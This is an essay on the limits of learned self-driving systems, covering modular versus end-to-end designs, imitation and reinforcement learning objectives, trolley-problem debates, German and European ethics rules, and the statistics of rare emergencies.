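# Limits of deep-learning driving systems in ethically sensitive situations: opacity, bias and value misalignment

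## How a learned driving system works

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a journey. For about two decades, engineers built that software mainly as a chain of separate programs, many of them written by hand. Much of it now consists of neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Most of the examples are recordings of people driving, and others come from simulated traffic.

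Some driving decisions shift risk or harm from one person to another, or involve a trade-off between safety and another value, such as punctuality. For example, giving a cyclist more room moves the car closer to oncoming traffic, and braking hard for a child puts the car's passengers at risk from the lorry behind. Critics of learned driving point to three problems in these ethically sensitive situations: opacity (people cannot trace why the system produced a decision), bias (the system works worse for some groups of people than for others) and value misalignment (its learned behaviour departs from the values its makers or the public intend it to serve). How serious each problem is depends partly on the system's design, and designs differ a good deal.

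### One pedestrian, two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h down a city street. Forty metres ahead, a woman is 1.5 metres from the edge of the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second.

A modular driving system deals with the woman in separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the predominant design, with neural networks increasingly used within the individual modules. Perception merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a model of the surroundings, where she appears as an entry with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where she will go. If she keeps walking, she will have covered four metres and be in front of the car when it reaches her in 2.9 seconds. The module also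 assigns a probability to her stopping at the kerb. Planning then compares several trajectories, which are timed paths for the vehicle over the next few seconds. One holds the speed, one swerves, and one brakes at about 2.8 metres per second squared, which stops the car five metres short of her. A cost function adds up penalties for closeness to people, discomfort and delay, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Control turns that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

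If the car still hits her, an engineer can check the records to see whether she was missing from the list of objects, the forecast wrongly predicted that she would wait at the kerb, or the penalty for passing close to a person was too small. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the fixed interfaces between modules also let a company test one component alone and replace it without proving the safety of the whole system again.

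The same interfaces lose information. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which perception detects similar free space ahead. In one, the car is on a motorway beside a queue of traffic and can use the space. In the other, a school has just let out, a school bus is waiting across the street, and children may come out between the parked cars, so even the legal speed could be too high. A map of free space does not show that difference. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a perception module may score better on detection without helping the planner much.

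Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave another reason for abandoning the modular design in his conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Tesla's engineers had found that "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a puddle that fills the car's side of a two-way road. A driver who can see that the road is clear goes round it in the oncoming lane, but an engineer who writes the cost function has to assign one number to the unpleasantness of the puddle and another to the risk of the oncoming lane, and the right numbers change from scene to scene. The argument is good, but abandoning the cost function also removed the one place where an outsider could have looked up how the car weighs one person's risk against another person's convenience.

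An end-to-end driving system is a single model, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or controls, with no hand-written planner in between. It takes in camera images of the woman and outputs a trajectory or a braking command. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of driving produces about two billion input tokens (the small units into which the network divides its data) and that the output is about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration values. The woman's position, speed and likely next step may well affect the calculations in between, but no component has to record them, so engineers no longer have an object-list entry for her, a forecast of her path, or the rejected trajectories with their costs. After a collision, they can tell from the video and the command that the output was wrong, but not whether the network failed to detect her, predicted that she would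 wait, or gave too little weight to the danger she was in.

Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if its parts are trained together to produce the final driving plan, and many research models that meet this definition still produce intermediate object lists or maps. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, makes a similar point in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He says the term describes a way of training in which the error at the output corrects every part of the network, and that a network with separate modules can be trained this way too. Tesla's network can also report objects, traffic lights or road edges on request, according to Elluswamy, who calls these outputs auxiliary. They help with finding faults, but a correct auxiliary picture of the woman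 proves only that the information was somewhere in the network, not that the braking command depended on it. A modular planner, by contrast, has only the object list to work from.

### What training minimises and maximises

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, and here, in its simplest form, it is the average squared distance between the predicted trajectory and the recorded one:

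L(θ) = (1 / NT) · Σᵢ Σₜ ‖ŷᵢₜ(θ) − yᵢₜ‖²

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, N for the number of recorded scenes, and T for the number of time points in each trajectory, for instance six points over three seconds. The two Σ signs add up the errors over every scene i and every time point t. The human-driven car's position is yᵢₜ, the network's predicted position is ŷᵢₜ(θ), and the double bars give the distance between them. Training adjusts the weights to make L small.

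If the recorded driver stopped five metres short of the woman, the last point adds one square metre to the sum whether the model plans to stop four metres short or six. The formula has no term for the woman, so she affects the result only through what drivers in the recordings did near people like her.

The model also needs to know the route, because the same view of a junction can call for a left or right turn. Developers therefore feed in a navigation command along with the images, a method that Guan and colleagues describe as conditional imitation learning. This does not fix the other weakness they describe, which is that small errors carry the car into situations that rarely appear in the recordings.

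Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial, usually in simulation. The model acts, the simulator works out what follows, and a reward function turns each moment into a number. Training maximises the expected discounted reward:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ],  with t = 0, 1, …, H

Here sₜ is the state of the traffic at step t, aₜ is the action that the model with weights θ takes in that state, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for that action, and H is the last step of the drive. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many simulated drives, since traffic and the model's actions vary from run to run. With ten steps a second and γ at 0.99, a collision three seconds away counts 74 per cent as much as an immediate one.

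Someone has to define the reward function r, for example by subtracting many points for a collision and fewer for harsh braking, and adding some for every metre of progress. The PDM score, a research benchmark, combines collisions, lane keeping, comfort and progress in this way. These numbers set a trade-off between the woman's safety and the passengers' time, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

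Guan and colleagues find that reinforcement learning has played a smaller part than imitation learning in end-to-end driving research and works best as a supplement to imitation, for example to train a model to recover from its own errors. Companies combine the two methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which the driving model drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, while a second model, the Critic, grades its driving. Tesla's release notes do not give its reward function, but those for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving, reprinted in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), mention an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage.

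Vision-language-action models, a newer family, take images and text and produce both a written account and a driving action. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites DriveGPT4, a research model that accepts sensor data and questions and returns control signals with explanations. These models can use general knowledge from outside the driving recordings. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where it is sensible to turn round or take another route even if the lanes beside it are free. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that vision-language models, on which these systems are built, are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so the company runs one alongside a faster network. The written account also may not truthfully report what produced the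 action.

### Replaying a recording or letting the model drive

An open-loop test gives the model a recording and compares the trajectory it proposes with the one the human drove, without ever carrying out the proposal. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can penalise safe plans and reward dangerous ones. If the recorded driver steered round the woman and the model plans to brake, the test counts the difference as an error, although both manoeuvres may be safe. A plan that runs thirty centimetres to the side of the recorded path scores very well, even if that shift is enough for the car to hit her. Guan and colleagues conclude that distance from a recording is limited evidence of safe driving. Elluswamy, who works in the industry, similarly says that open-loop results "might look amazing" and the car may still drive badly.

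In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, and each action changes what the sensors pick up next. If the model brakes late, it has to deal with the consequences. These tests can take place on a road or in a simulator where other road users react to the car. Some benchmarks are only partly closed-loop. The car follows the model's planned trajectory, but everyone else stays on their recorded paths, so a pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace even if the car fails to slow down.

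Elluswamy showed a closed-loop test based on a real drive in which the car had passed somewhat too close to a pedestrian. Tesla's engineers reran the drive using a network the company had trained to generate the images from all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. With newer driving software, the simulated car moved aside earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle. The clip shows how such a test works, but one chosen example cannot show how often the newer software responds correctly. The test also depends on a second learned model, because a network generates the simulated street and pedestrian.

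### Whether a person can still step in

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. At level 3, the software does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the software drives within a set area or under set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. Companies also use the trade label "L2+". A Wayve funding statement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website describes L2+ as "hands off" and levels 3 and 4 as "eyes off".

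In the case of the woman at the kerb, whether anyone can correct a bad plan depends on the car's level of automation. At level 2, the driver has 2.9 seconds to correct it, minus the time it takes to notice that the car is not braking. At level 4, no one can correct the software's plan.

Tesla has both driver-supervised and unsupervised systems. In customers' cars the driver "is responsible for remaining fully engaged", according to Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Its Robotaxi service had covered nearly two million miles without driver supervision by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. The British company Wayve opened its first public ride service in London in September 2026 with a safety operator behind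 the wheel of every car. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that an operator briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration for the news agency AFP two days before the launch.

### Who uses which design

In a fully end-to-end car, the network's trajectory goes straight to the controls, while in a hybrid a separate component checks the trajectory first and can reject it. It is hard to tell from outside which design a company sells, because most of the evidence comes from talks, release notes and blog posts by people with a product to promote. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey where there was too little technical detail to compare them.

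Tesla most clearly claims to use a fully end-to-end design. Elluswamy describes a single large network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces the next action, with no explicit perception step. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints release notes from November 2026 in which Tesla says that navigation at the start and end of a trip is now also learned end to end, from the routes its customers prefer, and that the rest of the route will follow. Tesla also says that one generated visualization replaces the explicit model signals behind the driver's display. In the talk, Elluswamy does not mention an independent component that checks the network's commands before the car carries them out, and Tesla has not disclosed whether one exists.

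Wayve describes itself in similar terms. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, chief executive Alex Kendall accepts the summary "sensor inputs, motion output, gigantic neural net in the middle", though only "at a very simple level". That qualification may matter, because Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its architecture and could find no details of how it works or what it does. Wayve may be selling a hybrid system as end-to-end, or the sub-system may be another learned part of the same network.

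The chip maker Nvidia appears here mainly as a supplier. Nvidia's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI* presents Wayve's technology as able to run on Nvidia's in-car computers, and it endorses end-to-end learning, in which one comprehensive driving intelligence replaces separate perception networks. It does not establish how far Nvidia relies on this approach in its own driving software, since the same chips can run a modular system.

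Waymo's system is the clearest hybrid, and the company has published the most about its structure. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a second interprets the scene as a whole, and a decoder uses both to forecast the movements of other road users and plan a trajectory for the car. All three are trained together end-to-end, with errors passing back from the decoder to the other two. But the system also outputs objects and road layout in a form that engineers and software can check, and a separate validation layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Understanding AI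 suspects that the differences between the two approaches are smaller than either camp admits.

If the first plan would drive the car into the woman at the kerb, the validation layer, another piece of software, can still reject it. How likely it is to do so depends on where it gets its information. Waymo describes the layer as independent and AI-based, but in the company's 2025 account, the decoder that generates the trajectory also generates signals for validating it. If the layer takes its list of objects from the same network that overlooked her, it has no basis for rejecting the plan. Waymo does not say in either of its posts whether the layer has its own perception.

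## Which traffic situations raise moral questions

Braking for a woman at the kerb raises no moral question if nothing is close behind the car, because she is safe and the passengers lose a few seconds. A driving decision can become ethically sensitive when the car can no longer avoid a collision, when ordinary driving places small risks on one person or another, or when obeying a traffic rule harms someone without serving the rule's purpose.

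### Collisions, everyday risk and traffic rules

In an unavoidable-collision dilemma, the car will hit someone or something whatever it does, and the manoeuvre determines who gets hurt. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, imagined children playing on a hillside road. The car can carry on towards them or go over the cliff with its occupant.

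Philosophers compare such cases with the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced. In it, the brakes of a trolley (a tram) fail, and the driver can either stay on a track where five workmen will die or steer onto another where one will. Keeling defines a trolley case as one with two possible actions, each with a certain result, where neither action serves the interests of everyone affected.

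Everyday driving distributes risk in less dramatic ways. A manoeuvre will probably hurt nobody, but it makes an injury slightly more likely for one person and slightly less likely for another. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with car engineers at Stanford, recounts in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that they spent their lab meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing, when he had expected them to discuss whose life it should save. He points out that any car moving faster than walking pace may hit a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is too slow to be useful. Somebody therefore has to decide how much danger is acceptable in exchange for shorter travel times.

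On a 300-metre stretch past a school, a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in about nine metres, assuming that it reacts in half a second and then brakes at seven metres per second squared. From 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres, so if a child steps out ten metres ahead, the car is still doing 44 km/h when it reaches the child. Driving the stretch at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds 14 seconds to the passengers' trip. A human driver who goes too fast here endangers the children on one street, whereas a speed setting in software applies to every car that runs it. As Himmelreich puts it, "Algorithms become policy". He doesn't think that copying human drivers would solve the problem, because they distribute risk and delay unfairly. In Portland, researchers found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer.

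Following a traffic rule can sometimes conflict with the rule's purpose. Suppose a car is queuing beside a solid centre line when an ambulance comes up behind. The line is meant to keep cars out of the path of oncoming traffic. If the other lane is empty, moving a metre across the line endangers nobody and may get a patient to hospital sooner. A planner that treats the line as an absolute limit keeps the car in place and blocks the ambulance. One that weighs the line against other factors can make room, but it might also cross the line to save its passengers half a minute. Waymo's validation layer could let the car move over only if its version of traffic law contains an exception for ambulances.

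The Ethics Commission ran into the same difficulty with its rule 7, which requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission concedes that this can go wrong when the damage to property is an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a big city's power grid, since people may be hurt too. It kept the rule because engineers can build it now and it should prevent the most accidents in most cases. That seems sensible for a hand-written planner, but the rule is less help with a network that has learned from recordings, because such a network has no list of rules to add it to.

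### A car between a lorry and a cyclist

Everyday traffic risks can pose a moral choice even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a lorry drives alongside on its left, and the car has 2.5 metres of free space to divide between the two sides. The numbers in this example are invented.

Harm runs from 0 (unhurt) to 100 (dead). If the car hits the cyclist, the cyclist suffers 50 points of harm and nobody else suffers any. If the car hits the lorry, the car's only passenger suffers 20 points and the lorry driver 1. The risk to person i at lateral position x is the probability of each collision times the harm it would do to that person:

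Rᵢ(x) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · hᵢₖ

Here k indexes the two possible collisions, pₖ(x) is the probability of collision k at position x, and hᵢₖ is the harm that collision would cause person i. The table gives the number of collisions and the resulting risks, in points of harm, per million overtakings.

| Gap to cyclist | Gap to lorry | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Lorry driver's risk | Total risk |
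|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 40 | 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,210 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 1,420 |
| 1.8 m | 0.7 m | 16 | 36 | 800 | 720 | 36 | 1,556 |

An engineer who wants the lowest total risk leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres, while one who wants to protect the person at most risk leaves 1.8 metres. The cyclist bears the most risk in every row, and that risk is lowest at 1.8 metres. Moving from 1.5 to 1.8 metres lowers the cyclist's risk by 200 points and raises the combined risk to the other two by 336.

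The two engineers can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about where the car should drive. The first can argue that the lower total means less injury over millions of overtakings. The second can answer that the cyclist has no bodywork or airbag and gains nothing from the passenger's journey. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule for crashes that resembles the second engineer's view. As Keeling describes it, the car should choose the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance of surviving.

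The estimates of harm matter as much as the principle. If a better airbag halves the passenger's harm to 10 points, the total falls to 1,220 at 1.5 metres and to 1,196 at 1.8, and both engineers choose 1.8. A manufacturer that misjudges crash injuries by a factor of two may therefore make its cars take a different path, even if its ethical principles stay the same.

A careful driver might also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. That would lower all three risks but add perhaps 20 seconds to the trip, which again raises Himmelreich's question about safety and travel time. That question can't be answered with a rule based only on risk, because under such a rule the car should always wait.

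Researchers have built planners that calculate the distribution of risk explicitly. With a car trained by imitation, nobody need ever have compared the risks.

### The dispute over trolley cases

Public debate has focused on unavoidable collisions, partly because of the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should kill. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor model of real crashes. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reviews their arguments and the replies.

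People in the car industry often say that such dilemmas are too rare to matter. A Freewheeling blog post, *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If one dilemma arose every 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That rate is only an assumption, so the calculation shows only that a rare event can still happen often. At that rate, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would have had about a one-in-sixty chance of including a dilemma, so a record without any is weak evidence of how often they occur. Rarity is a better reason to give dilemmas lower priority than to dismiss them. Cars pass cyclists constantly, and a small error in the gap they leave is repeated every time.

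Some critics go further and deny that the dilemma can arise at all. According to Keeling's summary, Himmelreich has argued that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a trolley-style dilemma, while a car going fast enough to face one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory and Vehicle Dynamics* that an emergency stop is the best response in every real case of this kind. Nyholm notes that this assumes the car is in working order and has good brakes.

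I find no fault with the mechanics, but they don't dispose of the moral question.

Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him and saves them. Most people would say that the car may brake, even though braking does more harm. If they are right, the reason has to be moral, such as the difference between killing someone and letting someone die. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, similarly concludes that a car should not swerve to avoid a person in its path if that puts others at risk, even if it is right to divert the trolley in the original trolley problem.

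Keeling uses the motorcyclist case to answer a group of researchers who hold that the main safety goal of any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm. He argues that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the case will ever occur. He compares it to the ideal gas law, which no real gas fits exactly but which is still useful because many gases come close. The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but there is no known way to measure the gap between a moral judgement about a tidy case and the right judgement about a messy one.

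Uncertainty is the most serious of Nyholm and Smids's objections. In a trolley case everyone knows what each action will lead to, whereas a car's software has only probabilities. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car should take the action a that maximises

Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

The ωᵢ are the possible states of the situation, such as the cyclist wobbling or riding straight. The software gives each state a probability cr(ωᵢ), xᵢ is the outcome of action a in that state, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Keeling says that trolley cases help to settle u, which must be settled before anyone can work out expected value.

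The case of the lorry and the cyclist shows a gap in this reply. All three positions can lead to the same outcomes (an injured cyclist, a collision with the lorry, or no collision), but with different probabilities. If u counts only the harm in each outcome, the formula selects the position with the lowest total risk and gives no weight to the claim of the worst-off person. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so he could perhaps count an unfair share of the risk as a bad feature of an outcome. But we can't work out how much weight that unfairness should have from a case in which everyone knows who will die.

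Nyholm and Smids also complain that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Teachers who present the trolley problem usually tell students to ignore who would go to jail, but that question comes up at once after a real crash. Nyholm cites the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who argue that a person whose recklessness caused the danger may have to bear more of the risk. If the lorry is drifting out of its lane, for example, the cyclist has a stronger claim to the extra room. Keeling answers that other considerations don't make the ones in trolley cases irrelevant. That is true, but Keeling thereby concedes that trolley cases supply only part of the answer.

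The trolley problem also leaves the decision to one person, whereas manufacturers, regulators and the public all have a stake in how a self-driving car behaves, and they settle it long before any emergency. Himmelreich concludes that society needs a political compromise, because people will go on disagreeing about morality. His view is supported by an episode in 2016, when Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. After an outcry, he claimed that the press had taken his words out of context, and the company left the question open.

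Keeling accepts that the public must find the answer acceptable but denies that public preferences alone can make it right, since a majority might choose an immoral rule. He argues against the view that a formula should combine everyone's preferences into a single ranking. According to Nyholm, Himmelreich meant something looser, closer to public deliberation that ends in principles people can share, so part of Keeling's reply does not apply to Himmelreich's view.

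The objection to trolley cases most relevant to learned driving is that they suggest explicit rules for the car to follow, and neural networks don't follow explicit rules. Keeling calls this decisive against algorithms such as Leben's, which also need survival probabilities that the software is unlikely to have. But he defends the use of trolley cases by distinguishing how a car decides from the standard people use to judge its decision. Engineers can use a principle as a standard without programming it into the car. For instance, they could run an end-to-end system past a thousand simulated cyclists, measure how much room it leaves them, and ask whether the resulting risks are fair. This works, but it leaves open how to change the network if the risks are unfair.

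Nyholm now thinks it is worth comparing traffic situations with trolley problems as one method among several, if only because listing the differences shows what matters on the road. The differences he lists, risk and responsibility, matter most in the everyday decision of how much space to leave a cyclist.

### What the German and European panels recommend

The German commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules in June 2017 that put prevention first. Under rule 5, manufacturers must design vehicles so that dilemmas don't arise, and the vehicles must drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. According to rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question.

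The commission's Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, explained why in a TUM interview, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replied that human dignity is inviolable and that a car should not decide based on such characteristics.

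The commission found it harder to decide how the number of victims should count. Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission reconciles the two according to when the decision is made. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest, much like a vaccination programme, even though it harms a few people. Once particular people are in danger, the car may not sacrifice one of them to save several others. The members could not agree on what to do when several people are already under immediate threat and the only question is how many to save.

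In the lorry example, no sideways move meets the condition that everyone's risk must fall equally, because each one lowers one person's risk and raises another's. Slowing down might meet it. The risks don't even out over a lifetime for somebody who cycles everywhere and never rides in an automated car, though a defender of the lowest total risk could argue that they do for most people, who are sometimes passengers and sometimes cyclists. Rule 5 gives clearer guidance here and favours leaving the cyclist a wider gap, or waiting.

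The European Commission's independent expert group followed in September 2020 with 20 recommendations. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) covers fairness and explainability as well as road safety. The group's chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, but the group dealt with dilemmas together with road safety and risk, according to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Expert Group Issues Connected and Automated Vehicle Privacy Recommendations* (2021). Connected Automated Driving's *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility published* (2020) includes, among the questions behind the report, whether automated vehicles put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. A choice between two victims can't answer that question, because it concerns how risk falls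 on whole groups of road users.

Neither panel could make law, but *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) argues that European and UN human-rights law already forbids choosing victims by personal attributes. In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement its commission's rules (Bird & Bird, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*). In 2021, the German parliament put part of these rules into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which covers driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The section requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and, if danger to one life or another is unavoidable, not to weigh people by personal characteristics. It does not prescribe how to divide small risks between a passenger and a cyclist.

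Even the ban on personal characteristics is hard to check in a learned system. A car should give a child on the pavement more room than an adult, because a child is more likely to run into the road. Age is a legitimate basis for predicting what someone will do, but not for deciding whose life counts for more. In a modular system, an inspector can look in the prediction module to see whether age affects predictions, and in the cost function to see whether it affects how lives are valued. With an end-to-end network, the inspector can't tell from seeing the car give a child more or less room which of these uses of age is responsible.

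## What recorded driving does and does not teach

An end-to-end network learns how much room to give a child on the pavement from the drivers in its training recordings. Those recordings contain a lot of lane keeping and queueing but hardly any children stepping out between parked cars. They also show what the drivers did but not why, and they include the drivers' bad habits.

### Too few emergencies

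In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as that. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than F, the cars must drive until that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

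(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

By the statisticians' rule of three, a fleet must drive about 3/F miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than F per mile. The 3 arises because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is small. With F at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would probably kill somebody over that distance, and more miles would then be needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles.

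In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, just short of the RAND figure. Over that distance, a fleet with the 2013 national death rate would cause about 2.9 deaths on average and have a roughly one-in-nineteen chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would be borderline evidence of a lower rate. Waymo's safety pages, with data to March 2026, give no separate figure for fatal crashes because the company has too few miles for statistical significance. Waymo also pools the miles of all its software versions, including those it has since replaced, because splitting them would weaken the statistics further.

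Injuries are common enough to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about four million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). This is strong evidence about ordinary safety but much weaker evidence about any one rare situation, because a car could handle that situation badly every time without visibly changing the overall crash rate.

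Rarity also makes such situations hard to learn, a problem that Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the curse of rarity. At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights. Suppose that one scene in a million is safety-critical and that a batch holds 1,000 scenes. About 999 batches in 1,000 then contain no critical scene at all. The ordinary scenes teach the network nothing about safety on average, but they still vary at random, and that variation shifts the weights. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Liu and Feng derive how much noise this adds:

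σ²(all scenes) ≥ σ²(critical scenes only) / ρ

Here σ² is the variance of one scene's contribution to the gradient and ρ is the share of critical scenes. If ρ is one in a million, training on everything is at least a million times as noisy as training on the critical scenes alone. The result assumes that the size of a scene's contribution does not depend on whether the scene is critical. Liu and Feng think this plausible mainly at the start of training, when the weights are still random, so the factor of a million is an illustration and nobody has measured it in a driving network. The result still explains why a larger fleet helps less than one might expect. Ten times as many recordings contain ten times as many emergencies and uneventful scenes, so ρ stays the same.

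The rarity of serious events would matter less if training gave them more weight. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that standard training objectives weight every example equally. Safety engineers usually define risk as exposure (how often something happens) times severity (how bad it is). The number of examples already reflects exposure, but engineers have to add severity by giving some examples extra weight or repeating them. Someone must then decide how much more an injured child should count than a scraped wing mirror. Leaving the weights equal is also a decision, and a poor one, because it treats both as equally serious.

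Even perfect weights would not determine the right behaviour. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a car that can escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind only by running a red light. Whether it should do so depends on how much this endangers people nearby. Recordings show many drivers waiting at red lights but almost none with a good reason to run one. A network trained on them may keep its passengers in the truck's path, or pull away and hit someone on the crossing. Engineers can infer little about which it would do from its behaviour at ten thousand ordinary red lights.

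### Small errors that grow

Imitation can go wrong in everyday traffic too. Careful drivers hardly ever come within half a metre of a cyclist, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from being that close. If the network steers slightly too far towards the cyclist, the next camera image differs a little from anything in its training data. Its next decision is then less reliable, and the car may drift further.

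Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose that a model makes the wrong decision with probability ε in the situations that human drivers got into, and that a drive consists of T decisions. With plain imitation, the extra mistakes over the whole drive can number up to εT². If the model also learns from corrections to its own driving, and makes errors at the same rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, the limit falls to εT, provided that a single mistake is cheap to repair. At ten decisions a second, 100 decisions take ten seconds. With ε = 0.001:

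plain imitation: εT² = 0.001 × 100² = 10

with corrections: εT = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

The square arises because the first mistake can occur at any of the 100 steps, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too, since the car is now somewhere no recorded driver went. A longer drive has more steps at which the first mistake can occur and more steps that can follow it. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds raises the first figure to 40 but the second only to 0.2.

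Both figures are upper limits, and a car that drifts on a wide, empty road usually recovers. But Ross and colleagues show that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so better mathematics alone can't remove it.

In their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the model drives, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the model is trained again with those answers added to the data. They tested it on a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where mistakes hurt nobody. On a public road, recording such a correction would mean letting the car drift towards a real cyclist. Guan and colleagues describe ways driving researchers have avoided this. ChauffeurNet, a research model, was trained on artificially disturbed versions of recorded drives to give it examples of recovery. In *Learning by Cheating*, a teacher model with full knowledge of the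 traffic trained a second model that had only camera images.

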